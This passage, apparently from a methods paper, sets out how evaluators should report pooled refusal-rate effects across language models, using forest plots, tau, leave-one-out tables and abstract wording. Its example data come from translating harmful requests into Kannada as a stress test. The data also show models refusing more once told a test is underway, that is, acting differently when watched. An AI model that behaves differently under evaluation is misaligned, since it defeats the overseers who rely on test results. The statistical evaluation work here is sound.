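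Qwen2.5-72B           ----o----|
Sarvam-M                 ----o-|--
Equal average               --x|-
```

The conflict between Gemma and the two Qwen models is obvious here but can't be seen from the average alone. In the usual medical version, each estimate is a block whose area shows its weight, and a diamond shows the pooled effect. Deeks and colleagues explain that the larger blocks draw the eye to the studies that dominate the result. If the blocks were sized by usage weights, they would show at once that most of the average came from Gemma.

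A second plot should show the effects on harmless requests, because a model can achieve a high refusal rate by refusing indiscriminately. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did best but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

**Tau and the prediction interval.** Deeks and colleagues say a random-effects mean and its confidence interval are not a sufficient summary, so reports should include tau alongside the mean. They encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, and warn that with fewer studies the interval can be spuriously wide or narrow.

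Reporting tau in points departs from medical practice. Deeks and colleagues generally advise pooling odds ratios or ratios of rates, which tend to be more consistent across trials than risk differences, and then converting the result to absolute terms. Because the Kannada average changes with the scale, a report should give results on both scales.

A test for opposite directions helps readers judge whether chance could explain the estimates on the wrong side of zero in a forest plot. The test has low power, so a report should not present a non-significant result as proof that the models agree.

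**Leaving out one model at a time** shows whether the conclusion depends on a single model. The next table shows the results for the Kannada comparison and for the effect of announcing a test, averaged over all six languages.

| Model left out | Kannada against English, points | Announced test against plain cue, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.6 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −10.6 | +14.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +12.2 |
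| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | +13.2 |
| Sarvam-M | −2.0 | +14.9 |

The announcement effect barely changes when one model is left out. The language effect becomes large and clearly negative without Gemma (interval −15.4 to −5.7) but slightly positive without Qwen3-32B. Researchers should publish the whole table, since quoting only one row would be another form of selective reporting. When several models come from the same developer, they should also leave out each developer's models in turn.

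**Preregistered subgroups.** Explanations chosen after seeing the results are weak evidence, but Deeks and colleagues allow researchers to explore an important feature they overlooked in the protocol if they label the analysis post hoc. Gringras describes preregistration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, so adopting it would be a large change.

Releasing the outcome for every model, prompt and condition lets readers run paired tests, apply their own weights and check the labels. Garg and colleagues released all 47,880 judged responses, so others can do a paired analysis of languages, which is impossible from the published percentages alone.

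*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold material that could help people misuse a model, and to hold back part of a benchmark so that developers cannot train on it. Evaluators can usually still publish a table of refusals with a code number for each prompt, which lets readers pair and reweight the results but not check the labels.

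### Comparison with existing guidance

Most of these items are already standard in medicine. PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews, covers each study's effect and its precision, measures of heterogeneity, analyses of its possible causes, sensitivity analyses and the availability of data. The Cochrane handbook adds advice on prediction intervals and on comparing subgroups. Neither requires reviewers to test formally for effects in opposite directions or to weight results by how widely people use each treatment. Medical reviewers need such weights less because doctors usually choose between treatments, while someone estimating the total harm from AI has to consider all the models in use.

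Guidance on AI evaluation is newer and mostly concerns the score of a single model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires at least a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and the number of runs. ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and a statement of the evaluation's purpose and context of use. Studies often omit even these basics. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 sets of results in a review of studies on AI in hiring, and 21 gave only point estimates.

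A paper could meet all these minimum standards and still leave readers with no idea that Gemma and Qwen3-32B moved in opposite directions.

Official guidance on benchmarks does not yet fill this gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document recommends defining in advance what an evaluation measures and measuring any sub-components separately, but it explicitly excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that devotes one of its three sections to analysing and reporting results. In separate work for NIST, Keller and colleagues recommend disclosing the statistical model and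 its assumptions, which would show whether an analysis allowed effects to differ.

Two research proposals come closer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity analyses, tying conclusions to decision criteria set in advance, and disclosing limits on comparisons between models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) emphasises having enough data to study heterogeneity and interactions, but it covers experiments on how AI affects people and does not cover benchmarks.

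The eight items above would work best as part of the existing guideline for each type of study, so pooled effects don't need a separate checklist. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist for academic evaluations of AI, called VERSIO-AI, and says its items should ideally be added to existing guidelines in the same way.

### Two versions of an abstract

Many readers see only the abstract, so a pooled effect is most likely to mislead there. This sentence about the Kannada data would be accurate but misleading:

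> Across four language models, translating harmful requests into Kannada did not significantly change refusal rates (−2.6 percentage points, 95% CI −6.7 to +1.4).

This version is longer but sound:

> Translating 199 harmful requests into Kannada raised Gemma-3-27B's refusal rate by 21 percentage points (95% CI 14 to 28). It lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 17 points (9 to 26) and Qwen2.5-72B's by 10 (1 to 19). Sarvam-M's rate changed by −5 points (−12 to +3). Cut-off responses may explain part of the decreases.

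The sound version leaves out the average because nobody needs one for an equal mixture of these four models. With 30 models, an abstract could instead report how many clearly rose, how many clearly fell, the largest change in each direction, and tau.

Garg and colleagues write in their abstract that announcing the test brings refusals in the Indian languages "level with English". This claim rests on a pooled comparison. Averaged across the four models, the gap moved from −2.7 points under the plain cue to +1.1 when the test was announced, but the −2.7 includes opposite gaps of +11.2 points in Gemma and −12.5 in Qwen3-32B. The claim is still roughly true of each model, because the announcement narrowed the gap in all four, to between −3.1 and +4.6 points. The abstract could have said that the gap between languages ran in opposite directions in different models, and that announcing the test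 shrank it in every one.
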